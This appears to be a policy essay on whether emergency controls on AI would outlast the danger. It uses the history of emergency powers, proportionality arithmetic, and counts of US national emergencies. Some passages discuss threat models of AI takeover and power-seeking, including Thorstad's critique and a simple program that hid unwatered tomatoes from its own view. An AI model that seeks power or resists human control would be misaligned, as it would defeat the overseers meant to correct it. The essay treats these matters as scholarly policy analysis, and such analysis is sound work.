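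Most of the judges deferred to ministers and Parliament on whether there was an emergency, which the senior judge, Lord Bingham, regarded as largely a political question. But they judged the response to it for themselves. The law left British suspects at liberty, and it let foreign suspects go free if they agreed to leave for another country, where they could carry on plotting. Neither made sense if the threat was as grave as ministers said, so the judges found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. Only Lord Hoffmann denied that there was an emergency. He thought terrorists could kill many people but not destroy the nation, and that "laws such as these" were the real threat to its life.

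Hoffmann's reasoning would be little use against a claim of extinction, because extinction would destroy the nation. The majority's approach is more promising, because judges can ask whether a control fits the danger the government describes even though they can't settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone. If ministers banned large training runs as a threat to humanity but exempted their own defense laboratories, a court could see the mismatch without expertise in AI.

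The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009 that the detentions were disproportionate. It added that a state need not wait for disaster before acting, and it declined to hold that an emergency must be temporary. A government worried about AI could rely on both points. Because judges defer so readily on whether an emergency exists, most of the restraint has to come from proportionality, which means weighing a control's benefits against its burdens for as long as it lasts.

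### How extinction removes the limit, and how to restore it

All the figures in this calculation are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a threat lasts D years and a control yields a benefit b in each of them. The control costs c a year for those D years and for x more years during which it lingers after the threat has gone. It pays if

bD > c(D + x)

Suppose a threat lasts 3 years (D = 3), and a control brings a benefit of 2 (b = 2) in each of those years at a yearly cost of 1 (c = 1). The total benefit is 6. If the control stays in place for x years after the threat ends, its total cost is 3 + x, which exceeds the benefit once x is greater than 3. In general, a control whose yearly benefit is twice its yearly cost is worthwhile only if it outlasts the threat by no more than the threat's own length. So for ordinary dangers, it matters a great deal whether a control ends.

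Now suppose the control cuts the yearly chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, b is eight million expected lives a year. Suppose also that the control does great harm, with c equivalent to 1,000 lives a year. Its benefits still outweigh its harms unless it lingers for more than 23,997 years, and that limit is even longer if future generations count.

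Existential framing removes the limit on which controls can be justified. An official can concede every ordinary objection about money, lost freedoms and decades of delay in ending a control, and still conclude that the control is justified. Winter and Bullock come close to this reasoning when they write that, if such AI may arrive soon, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" will be worth doing for governments. Their own proposals are mild, but the same reasoning would justify harsh ones. The New Humanist essay warns that in a future panic, AI experts could dismiss judicial review and expiry clauses as luxuries because extinction can't be reversed.

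The sum goes wrong by charging the control only with ordinary costs. A control strong enough to prevent extinction also has some chance of ending in a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Let q be the yearly chance that the control leads to such a tyranny, counted as equally bad, and let r be the yearly cut in the risk of extinction. Ordinary costs are now small enough to ignore, and the control pays if

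rD > q(D + x), or x < D(r/q − 1)

The size of the catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels, so it no longer matters whether extinction would mean the loss of eight billion lives or trillions. With r at 0.1 percent, q at 0.01 percent and D = 3, the control breaks even when x is 27 years. The table gives results for other made-up figures.

| Yearly cut in extinction risk (r) | Yearly risk of permanent tyranny (q) | Years the threat lasts (D) | Break-even years of lingering (x) |
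|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 3 | 297 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 3 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3 | 0 |

Whether a control is justified depends mostly on the ratio of r to q, which varies with the kind of control. A worldwide surveillance system would greatly help its owners stay in power, so its q is probably high. Inspectors who visit a few dozen data centers would have much less power to abuse. The same fear of extinction might therefore justify decades of inspections but not universal surveillance for any length of time.

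A tyranny in one country, which later generations could overthrow, is not as bad as extinction, but the calculation treats them as equal. If tyranny counts for half as much, the 27 years become 57. The calculation also assumes that the threat ends. If it never does, the control cannot outlast it and is worth keeping in any year when r is greater than q, so someone has to keep checking whether r is still greater.

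### Whether to trust the arithmetic

Many philosophers distrust expected-loss reasoning because a large enough loss can dominate the calculation even when its probability is tiny. Bostrom himself wrote a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value.

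The usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe, such as 5 percent, aren't tiny, and people insure their houses against much less likely fires. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but a weaker reason to adopt any particular measure. Even if the overall risk is 5 percent, a law that foreign laboratories can ignore may have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Anyone proposing a control should therefore estimate how much it would reduce the risk, not just how large the risk is. Opponents of controls have to meet the same standard, so a one-in-a-billion chance that a reporting rule leads to eternal tyranny is no reason to reject it.

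Another objection is that the arguments for the threat are weak. One such argument is that advanced AI would seek power over humans because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. But he argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue it at the expense of everything else it values, just as someone who could use more money won't necessarily rob a bank. He sees even less reason to conclude that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that systems in training do pick up wrong goals, but that many of the standard examples involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to put a bucket over its head so that it would see no unwatered tomatoes.

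Thorstad also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. That is weak evidence, since a system's answer to a question may differ from what it does when working toward a goal. His main argument doesn't depend on this exchange, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a takeover as proven. He concludes that leading arguments fail to establish the danger, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is small. His paper also leaves aside deliberate misuse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate the danger of AI with harmful goals from the danger of people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which requires no power-seeking by the AI. They also point out that writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The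 distinction makes a large difference to the calculation, because a control's ordinary drawbacks count again if the catastrophe is recoverable.

The most damaging objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Spread evenly over a century, the survey's 5 percent is about 0.05 percent a year, so no control could cut the yearly risk by 0.1 points. A control that removed the whole 0.05 percent would break even at about 12 years, with q still at 0.01 percent. Hinton's 10 percent over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, and a control that halved it could linger for almost 50 years. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year close to 10 percent, and a control that removed a tenth of that could linger for nearly 300 years. The value of q is even less certain, since a permanent worldwide tyranny has never existed and there is no record from which to estimate how often emergency controls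 lead to one.

Defenders of the method answer that a government has to decide anyway, and that doing nothing also relies on assumptions about the numbers. That is true, but it justifies using the sum to see what a decision depends on, not to settle the decision. Someone who wants a worldwide surveillance system should have to say what they think r and q are and why. The evidence about x is far better, because governments have been declaring emergencies for more than a century and their laws are dated.

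## Why emergency powers outlast emergencies, and the case that they do not

The case for a harsh control depends partly on how long it lasts after the danger has passed. The best-known argument that such controls persist comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the American economic historian Robert Higgs asked how a federal government with a short list of constitutional powers grew so large in the twentieth century. According to the Independent Institute, which publishes the book, Higgs argued that a series of national crises wore away the old barriers to growth and left legacies that outlived each crisis.

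### The ratchet in five stages

Higgs drew each crisis as a line on a graph of the size of government over time. Government grows at its usual pace before the crisis, then expands quickly, levels off at a high point, shrinks as officials cut back, and returns to its usual pace of growth. The ratchet effect arises because the cuts remove only part of the expansion, so growth resumes from a higher point than government would otherwise have reached.

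The First World War is one of the book's cases. The federal government spent about $0.7 billion in the 1916 budget year, $18.5 billion in 1919 and $2.9 billion in 1925. By then the government had reversed almost nine-tenths of the wartime increase, but spending was still four times its prewar level, or about two and a half times after adjusting for inflation. Roughly $0.9 billion of the 1925 total was interest, mostly on money borrowed for the war. That part of the lasting increase gave officials no new authority.

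Spending figures also do not measure the scope of government's authority, which Higgs thought at least as important but which is harder to quantify. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 cost almost nothing to keep in force, yet in March 1933, more than fourteen years after the armistice, Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country for several days.

### What keeps a power in place

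Some of the people who run an emergency program will lose their jobs if it ends, and so may the contractors who supply it. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross argues that institutions set up to manage a crisis may continue long after it. His most recent example was the Department of Homeland Security, the largest reorganization of the US government in fifty years. If jobs and budgets decide how long a program lasts, one with a permanent staff should outlast a simple prohibition. The history of the War Industries Board, which directed American manufacturing in 1918, is consistent with that. President Wilson closed it within two months of the armistice, and many of its senior people were businessmen who worked for a dollar a year and had companies to go back to.

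Politicians also risk blame for repealing emergency powers. If a legislator leads the repeal of an anti-terrorism law and a bomb goes off a week later, voters will connect the two whether or not the law could have stopped the bomb. In Harvard National Security Journal's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (2013), Austen Givens writes that it is political death to be the person who "turned off the alarm system". Nobody runs a comparable risk by keeping the law a year too long, because its harms fall a little at a time on many people, or heavily on a few who have no votes. If blame is the main cause, powers should last longest against dangers that strike at random and never formally end, such as terrorism, because there is no event like an enemy's surrender to protect politicians from blame for repeal.

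Once an emergency power exists, people also judge the next proposal against it. Gross likens this to a medicine that a patient has to take in growing doses to get the same relief. In one of his examples, a bomb killed eight British soldiers in Northern Ireland in August 1988, and days later the government decided that suspects there could damage their defense by staying silent. Ministers talked about terrorists, but their order covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament adopted almost identical rules for England and Wales. The objections were louder this time, but people who had accepted the rule for Northern Ireland could hardly call it intolerable at home.

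Gross also notes that British officials and lawyers had argued since the early 1970s that professional criminals abused the right to silence, so the bombing may have been more an opportunity to limit that right than the source of the idea. If emergency powers last because the baseline shifts, they should spread from a small group of outsiders to everyone else and become harder to repeal with each year of routine use.

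Court rulings can outlast the measures they uphold. In 1944 the US Supreme Court, in *Korematsu v. United States*, upheld the army's exclusion of people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought that a military order, even an unconstitutional one, would probably last no longer than the emergency. But once judges find a constitutional justification for the order, he wrote, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. By his reasoning, a measure should do more lasting damage if judges endorse it than if they never review it.

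Jackson's warning has come partly true. No later government used *Korematsu* to intern citizens en masse, and in 2018 the Court disowned the decision. But when George W. Bush ordered military tribunals for foreign terrorism suspects in 2001, his lawyers relied on *Ex parte Quirin*, a 1942 ruling about German saboteurs. Gross notes that few lawyers had known of the ruling until then.

Officials find new uses for old powers, and Gross thinks this gets more likely as a law ages and people forget what it was for. The Nixon administration used the Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War law, to fund the invasion of Cambodia. Until the 1973 war, Israeli governments issued emergency regulations sparingly and mainly for security. After that, they issued them almost routinely in strikes and on monetary questions. One scholar of Israeli labor disputes saw a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could order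 people back to work more easily than negotiate with them. If reuse is the main reason emergency powers persist, broadly worded powers should last longest, because each new use brings new defenders.

Judges can limit the use of emergency powers. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), published by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, describes how the Supreme Court rejected President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt under a 2003 law meant for soldiers and President Trump's attempt to impose global tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Both laws remain in force.

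Inertia may be the most important reason emergency powers outlast emergencies. Most laws stay in force until someone repeals them, and repeal is hard. Suppose, hypothetically, that opponents have a 10 percent chance each year of winning a repeal. The law will last ten years on average. If it instead needs a yearly vote to survive, and its supporters win that vote 70 percent of the time, it will last a little over three. Public opinion could be the same in both cases, since a bill can fail in many ways without a majority opposing it. If inertia is the main cause, whether a power expires by default should predict how long it lasts better than the danger does.

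### Posner and Vermeule's reply

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend American judges' habit of deferring to the president in an emergency. They reject the two main arguments against it: the ratchet, in which emergency powers outlast the emergency, and the claim that frightened people make bad policy.

Their first objection is that believers in the ratchet have never identified a mechanism that lets powers grow but keeps them from shrinking. Several of the causes above do work in both directions. Agencies lobby for their budgets in calm times as well as after a crisis, and inertia protects an old privacy law as much as an old surveillance law. Their second objection is that if temporary powers reliably became permanent, sensible legislators would notice and refuse them or attach stricter limits. The ratchet theory therefore holds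 only if people keep making the same mistake.

Posner and Vermeule also suggest that presidential power grew because of long-term changes in technology and population. A country with 300 million people and nuclear weapons would probably have a stronger executive than the America of 1800 even if it had never declared an emergency. They add that individual rights may have grown over the same period, which would count against the view that each crisis leaves people less free.

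*Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) finally questions whether a ratchet would be bad. Airline security before September 2001 assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane. The attacks proved both assumptions wrong, and returning to the old procedures once the shock wore off would have been foolish. The paper also traces the abolition of slavery to the Civil War, Social Security to the Great Depression, and votes for women to the aftermath of the First World War. These changes were hard to reverse, and few people now would want to reverse them.

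Posner and Vermeule (2007) later broadened the argument in *Terror in the Balance*, where they argue that governments should have wide latitude to adjust liberties in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess them. Vermeule (2008) concedes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks instead whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

### Evidence from past emergencies

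Some of the record supports the skeptics. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) compares the Second World War, when the US government locked up more than 120,000 Japanese Americans, with the months after September 2001, when it rounded up fewer than 5,000 people, all of them foreigners. If each crisis started from where the last one finished, the second figure should have been larger. But the comparison is between the peaks of two crises, so it is weak evidence about what remained afterward. It also leaves out less visible powers, such as the FBI's national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. By Givens's figures, the number of these letters rose from about 8,000 in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004.

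The Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, a sympathetic review of Posner and Vermeule's work, goes further and claims that "restrictions have never outlasted emergencies". One of its examples is President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down while the Korean War was still going on. This shows that judges can stop a president during an emergency, but not that emergency powers fade on their own when the danger passes.

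Rent control in Washington, D.C., is a better example of recovery. In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld controls that Congress had imposed during the housing shortage after the First World War. Three years later Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a law resting on an emergency may stop being valid once the emergency ends, and that judges could examine the facts themselves. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this "ex post sunsetting", meaning that a court, not the law itself, sets the end date afterward.

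Both the steel and the rent cases fit badly with the advice that judges should defer. In a related criticism, the legal scholar David Cole (2008) argues in *No Reason to Believe* that because the public relies so heavily on the executive for security, the executive is unlikely to give liberty enough weight, and judicial review is essential to balancing the two. If American rights have recovered after emergencies, part of the reason may be that some judges refused to follow Posner and Vermeule's advice.

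The claim that restrictions never outlast emergencies is also false outside the United States. Fionnuala Ni Aolain, in *Terror Conflated?*, a review of the 2007 book, objects that Posner and Vermeule draw on six American emergencies and ignore research on other countries, which consistently finds that emergency powers persist. Her example is Britain's Defence of the Realm Act of 1914, whose methods spread to the colonies and helped shape modern cabinet government. The act ended after the war, but the afternoon closing of pubs, which ministers had introduced to keep munitions workers sober, stayed in ordinary law until 1988. She also thinks officials should face closer scrutiny the further they get from the original crisis.

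Gross's most striking case is Israel. In September 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that came close to martial law, mostly against the Jewish population, whose lawyers denounced them as a grave danger to life and freedom. Israel kept the regulations at independence in 1948. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. When he later led the government, it reformed the detention rules but argued that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Almost all the other regulations were still in force when Gross wrote in 2003. Posner and Vermeule could fairly answer that Israel's danger had not ended either, so the case shows how people come to accept a power they once hated, but it doesn't show that the power outlived its emergency.

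### Gross on normalization

Gross does offer a mechanism. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that a government can keep emergency and ordinary rules apart, and he cites a study of Ireland that explains how they merge. Parliament passes a special law against terrorists. The police interpret it more broadly, though still in terrorism cases, and the public, the legal profession and the judges come to accept the broader reading. The police then use the power against ordinary criminals. Eventually Parliament writes it into the ordinary criminal code, on the grounds that the police already use it this way. In Ireland this process ran from the Offences Against the State Act of 1939 to the Criminal Justice Act of 1984.

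This sequence can happen even when everyone acts rationally. Each step was small, and most of the legislators who consented to a narrow law in 1939 were not the ones who voted in 1984. The sequence also explains why the powers grow, because the police take the early steps and have little reason to reduce their own powers. In France the last step came much faster. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament made several emergency powers permanent in 2017, just before the emergency laws ran out.

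The sequence is less useful for separating bad persistence from learning. Posner and Vermeule credit fellow law professor Mark Tushnet with distinguishing two ways an emergency can change policy. It can give officials new information, or it can remove the political obstacles to something they already wanted. One rough test is whether they were asking for the measure before the crisis. Few people were demanding defenses against suicidal pilots before 2001, so those defenses look like learning. The British campaign against the right to silence began long before the 1988 bombing, so that looks more like opportunity.

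### What the data should show

People can find cases for either side because emergencies differ in the danger, the kind of power and the law behind it. The causes of persistence imply a pattern that researchers can check:

| | Should end sooner | Should last longer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Has an agreed end, such as a surrender | Could return at any time, such as terrorism | Fear of blame |
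| People affected | Most voters, every day | Foreigners, suspects or another small group | A new baseline |
| Machinery | A prohibition with no staff | A program with an agency and contractors | Jobs and budgets |
| Wording | Names one enemy or product | Covers threats in general | Reuse |
| Legal default | Lapses unless legislators vote to keep it | Continues unless they vote to end it | Inertia |

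If Posner and Vermeule are right, most of these differences should shrink once researchers allow for how long the danger lasted. A power against terrorism would last longer than a wartime power because terrorism lasts longer. The most informative comparison is between two powers against the same danger, one with an end date and one without. If the power with an end date usually lapses while the other stays in force, the danger can't explain the difference.

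Comparing emergency measures with and without end dates could overstate how well end dates work, because legislators may put them on measures they already expect to drop. Researchers would also have to count powers that were renewed or normalized as still in force.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* built yearly counts of regulatory restrictions in each American state to test for a ratchet during the Covid-19 pandemic. The counts run from 2018 to 2020, so they can show which states expanded their rules but not which rules those states kept after the pandemic.

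### A threat with no agreed end

Several commentators already expect controls on AI to persist. *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic* (Roger Bate, 2026) argues from the pandemic that "emergency framing is sticky" and that fear of AI could make permanent emergency government seem legitimate. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) warns that concern about existential risk could make emergency powers routine before any emergency occurs. One pandemic is weak evidence for a general rule about institutions, but two features of AI should make controls on it unusually hard to end.

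Nobody has agreed on what the end of an AI emergency would look like. Holmes could suggest that judges check whether Washington still had a housing shortage, but a judge asked to decide whether superintelligence was still dangerous would have no such fact to look up. Showing that one model was safe would not settle the question for its successor or for a model built abroad. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models were easier to lift because they concerned a particular fault that testers could check.

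The other feature is that a successful control hides the evidence about whether it is still needed. Suppose officials think a technology is equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and that a deadly one would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year without a control and a 0.1 percent chance with one. After ten quiet years without the control, officials should lower their estimate that the technology is deadly from 50 percent to about 26 percent, because a deadly technology would probably have caused a catastrophe by then. After ten quiet years with the control, their estimate should stay just under 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but any control that works very well will have this effect. The quiet years are consistent both with its supporters' claim that it prevented a catastrophe and with its opponents' claim that there was never anything to prevent.

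Dutch flood defenses avoid this problem because a gauge shows how high the river rose even when the dike held. AI controls would need an equivalent, such as tests of what advanced systems try to do inside a closed laboratory, or a public record of near misses. Without one, an official considering lifting a control has no evidence except the absence of disaster, and will take the blame if even a modest accident follows.

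AI controls also face pressure to loosen. AI companies have many lobbyists, while terrorism suspects have none, and competition with China gives governments their own reason to relax controls. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and the June controls lasted 18 days. The AI controls most likely to persist may therefore be those that large companies can easily tolerate or that keep out smaller rivals. Powers over the general public may also persist, because the public's objections are harder to organize.

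Posner and Vermeule's point about learning applies to AI too. If years of testing showed that advanced systems do resist human control, permanent limits would be justified by what officials had learned. But officials could learn this only if the controls still allowed someone to build and test such systems. A complete ban would offer the most protection if the danger is real, but it would also do the most to prevent anyone from finding out whether it is.

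## How often declared US national emergencies end

The national emergencies that US presidents have declared since 1976 are a good test of whether emergency measures recede, because each has a start date and a published text, and most have a published end. All of them fall under the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed to stop emergencies from continuing for decades.

### What Congress built in 1976, and what the Supreme Court removed

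The Senate committee that counted about 470 emergency provisions in 1973 also found four national emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt declared one during the bank runs of 1933, and Harry Truman declared another in 1950, after China entered the Korean War. Richard Nixon declared one in 1970 over a postal strike and one in 1971 over the balance of payments. The postal strike lasted about a week, but none of the declarations had an end date, and officials kept using them. The Kennedy administration relied on Truman's emergency to freeze Cuban assets in 1963.

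In 1978, the Act ended the powers that rested on these emergencies, and it set rules for new ones. According to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, a president has to name the laws he intends to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. The Cuban freeze survived because a 1977 law let presidents keep existing controls of that kind by renewing them each year, and they have kept renewing it.

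The original Act also let Congress end an emergency against the president's wishes by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. This was a form of legislative veto, a device Congress had written into many laws.

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives then voted to deport him, under a law that let either house overrule such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency did not meet this requirement because it did not go to the president.

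In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. A president can now keep an emergency in place with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives, enough to block an override, as happened with the border emergency in 2019.

The National Emergencies Act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether an emergency should end. Neither house held such a vote until the 2019 dispute over the border emergency, more than 40 years after the Act passed.

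### Counting the survivors

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists each declaration since the Act with its date and outcome. The version of 24 June 2026 has 91 entries. Two of them, from February 2024 and January 2025, only widen older emergencies. Of the other 89, 51 are in force and 38 have ended, meaning that a president revoked them, Congress terminated them or nobody renewed them.

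The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gave a different total, 48, in March 2026, when the list already had all 91 entries. The difference may come from three February 2025 tariff orders on Canada, Mexico and China. A January notice (Federal Register, 2026) renewed them along with other emergencies "declared or expanded", so one could fairly treat them as extensions of the border emergency.

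A total that includes emergencies from last year says little about whether emergencies end. The older ones are more informative, and the answer depends on how the count handles replacements:

| How the count treats replacements | Declared by end of 2001, still in force | Declared by end of 2015, still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Every declaration is separate | 10 of 34 (29%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Export-control and Russian uranium emergencies joined | 10 of 29 (34%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
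| Weapons-proliferation and terrorism emergencies joined as well | 10 of 24 (42%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Balkan emergencies joined as well | 10 of 21 (48%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |

The export-control emergencies show why the replacements matter. In October 1983 the Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind American export rules, expired, and Ronald Reagan declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. He ended it in December after Congress extended the statute, then declared another the following March when that extension ran out. George H. W. Bush declared one in 1990, Bill Clinton declared two in 1994, and George W. Bush declared one in August 2001. The presidents declared these emergencies because Congress had let the statute expire. In the raw count, five of them ended and one did not, but the rules stayed in force throughout, sometimes under the statute and sometimes under an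 emergency.

The 2001 emergency has continued even after Congress removed that reason by replacing most of the old statute in 2018. According to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024), a few sanctions provisions left over from the 1979 law still depend on the emergency. The president renewed it again in August 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' document of the same title (2026).

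The emergency over Russian uranium ended properly only on the second attempt. In 2000 Clinton declared an emergency to stop creditors from seizing Russian property connected with a deal to turn uranium from nuclear warheads into reactor fuel. Barack Obama declared a new emergency in 2012 to protect the same property, let the old one lapse in 2013, and ended the new one in 2015.

The other two adjustments need more judgment. Clinton's 1994 emergency on weapons proliferation, still in force, replaced three earlier ones on the same subject. Presidents also ended two narrower terrorism emergencies, one about the Taliban and one about groups opposed to the Middle East peace process, while keeping the broad one declared in September 2001. In 2003 Bush ended three emergencies over the former Yugoslavia in the same order that revised a newer one for the Western Balkans. The Yugoslav case is debatable,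 because the Balkan emergency has different targets and the earlier three arguably did end. If replacement doesn't count as receding, the second row of the table is a fairer measure than the first, and the third probably is too.

Counting the emergencies still in force also treats one from 1979 the same as one from 2015, although the older one has had much longer to end. Checking whether each lasted more than ten years avoids this. All 56 emergencies declared by the end of 2015 have had at least ten years to end, and 34 of them lasted longer than that. The share rose from 5 of the 20 declared before 1995 to 29 of the 36 declared from 1995 to 2015. Eight of the early ones were short because a later emergency on the same subject followed them, but excluding those eight raises the early share only to 5 of 12.

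### Who ended them

Presidents ended 32 of the 38. Five lapsed, and Congress ended one.

Yearly expiry was supposed to be the Act's main protection against stale emergencies. Emergencies on the Brennan Center's list have passed well over 500 anniversaries, and presidents have let them lapse less than 1 percent of the time. Even that figure overstates how well the rule works, because most of the lapsed emergencies overlapped with others or were later replaced. A 1980 order on Iran duplicated an emergency from the year before, and Obama had already replaced the uranium emergency before it lapsed. Two emergencies from 2020, over the electrical grid and critical minerals, also lapsed, but Trump declared a new emergency over the grid in August 2026, and his 2025 energy emergency covers critical minerals. Only the emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic lapsed with no other emergency covering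 the same ground.

The rule is weak because the president who uses a power also decides whether to renew it, and renewing it takes a short notice. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. Trump renewed the emergency on 3 November 2026 because, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), relations "have not yet normalized" and the 1981 agreements were still being carried out. Relations with Iran are bad, but a president could say the same about many countries indefinitely.

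A missed deadline may not matter much either. According to the Brennan Center, a separate Iran emergency from 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but it is still in force.

Presidents end emergencies more readily when a predecessor from the other party declared them. Trump renewed his border emergency on 15 January 2021, and Joe Biden ended it five days later. Biden renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it six days later. But a later president can easily reverse such endings. Biden ended the border and International Criminal Court emergencies that Trump had declared in his first term, and Trump brought both back in 2025. Another president could restore Biden's reporting rule for AI companies just as quickly.

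Congress has ended only one national emergency, the one Trump declared over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. In early 2023 the House voted 229 to 197 to end it, and the Senate voted 68 to 23. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it on 10 April, as he already planned to end the emergency on 11 May. The House majority was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Biden could have blocked the resolution.

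### Hurricanes and epidemics against standing threats

The blame explanation predicts that powers should last longest against dangers that never formally end. The list fits that prediction:

| Emergency | Declared | Status | Length by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | September 2005 | Bush revoked it in November 2005 | 8 weeks |
| H1N1 influenza | October 2009 | Lapsed | 1 year |
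| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 | 3 years |
| Weapons proliferation | November 1994 | In force | 31 years |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | September 2001 | In force | 24 years |
| Support for terrorism | September 2001 | In force | 24 years |
| Cyberattacks | April 2015 | In force | 11 years |

When the first three ended, officials had a measure that people broadly trusted, such as deaths or hospital admissions, and it had fallen far enough for someone to say that the worst was over. The danger had not disappeared. The H1N1 virus had become part of ordinary seasonal flu, and the coronavirus was still killing people in April 2023. Terrorism has no comparable measure, since nobody publishes a weekly count of planned attacks.

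Katrina is also a weaker example than it looks. The declaration suspended a law on minimum pay for workers on federal construction projects in the damaged area, and did not deal with rescue or relief. Bush withdrew it after objections from unions and members of his own party. It ended early partly because the people who bore the cost were organized American voters.

The emergency over the 2001 attacks began as a response to a single event, so in principle it could have ended like the others. But the declaration also covered the threat of further attacks, and it gave presidents powers over the armed forces, including calling up reservists, that they continued to find useful. Trump renewed it in September 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). An AI emergency declared after a specific accident could widen in the same way if its text also covered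 future accidents.

An emergency can be renewed even when the harm it addresses is measured and falling. In early December 2026 the White House renewed an emergency over the global drug trade, although overdose deaths had fallen by 14 percent and fentanyl deaths by 22 percent, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026). Overdoses still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the renewal may well be reasonable, but nobody has said how far deaths would have to fall before the emergency ended.

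Posner and Vermeule could accept nearly all of this, since terrorism and cyberattacks have not gone away either. The list can't settle the disagreement, because every emergency on it has the same one-year default. The cases that count against them are those where the original reason has gone but the emergency has stayed, such as the emergencies declared over the hostage crisis and the expired export statute. Another is an Iraq emergency declared in 2003 to protect the country's reconstruction fund from lawsuits. Obama ended that protection in 2014 but kept the emergency, which by then supported other measures, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

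### Most of the list is sanctions

The list marks only seven of the 91 entries as not involving the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Presidents have used that law for export controls and, for a year, tariffs, as well as sanctions. Going by their titles, about 64 entries, or seven in ten, mainly freeze foreign property or restrict dealings with foreign governments, groups or individuals.

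There are good reasons for sanctions emergencies to last. A president who freezes a dictator's assets wants to keep them frozen until the dictator changes course or falls, and the 1977 law requires an emergency to be in effect for the freeze to continue. Renewing the emergency may therefore mean only that the sanctions are still in place. Many of these emergencies ended when the targeted government changed. George H. W. Bush ended the Nicaragua emergency in 1990 after the Sandinista government lost an election, and the Panama emergency a few weeks later, after American troops had removed Manuel Noriega. Clinton ended the Haiti emergency in October 1994, the day before the elected president returned from exile.

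The costs of sanctions also fall mostly on foreigners, while a limit on training large AI models would fall on rich American companies. The share of listed emergencies still in effect therefore probably overstates how long such a limit would last.

Only seven entries fall outside the sanctions law, but they are a closer match. Three are still in force: the emergency over the 2001 attacks and two that regulate ships, one concerning Cuba and the other Russia. The other four covered Katrina, H1N1, the 2019 border dispute and Covid-19, and none lasted much more than three years. All four directly affected large numbers of people in the United States or large sums of federal money. But the border emergency was declared again four years after it ended, and four cases are too few to support a forecast.

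AI measures aimed at foreigners, such as the limits on investment in Chinese AI, look more like the rest of the list. Trump renewed the emergency behind those limits again in August 2026. So the same fear about AI could produce short-lived rules for American laboratories and long-lived ones for Chinese investors or foreign users of American models.

### More declarations since 2025

Presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025, according to a New York Times analysis of Brennan Center data, published in The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump declared 11 of the emergencies on the June list after returning to office, and his grid emergency in August brought the total to 12 in just over 19 months. He declared 13 in his entire first term. If the three tariff orders count as extensions of the border emergency, the total falls to nine,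 which is still more than the average for a full term.

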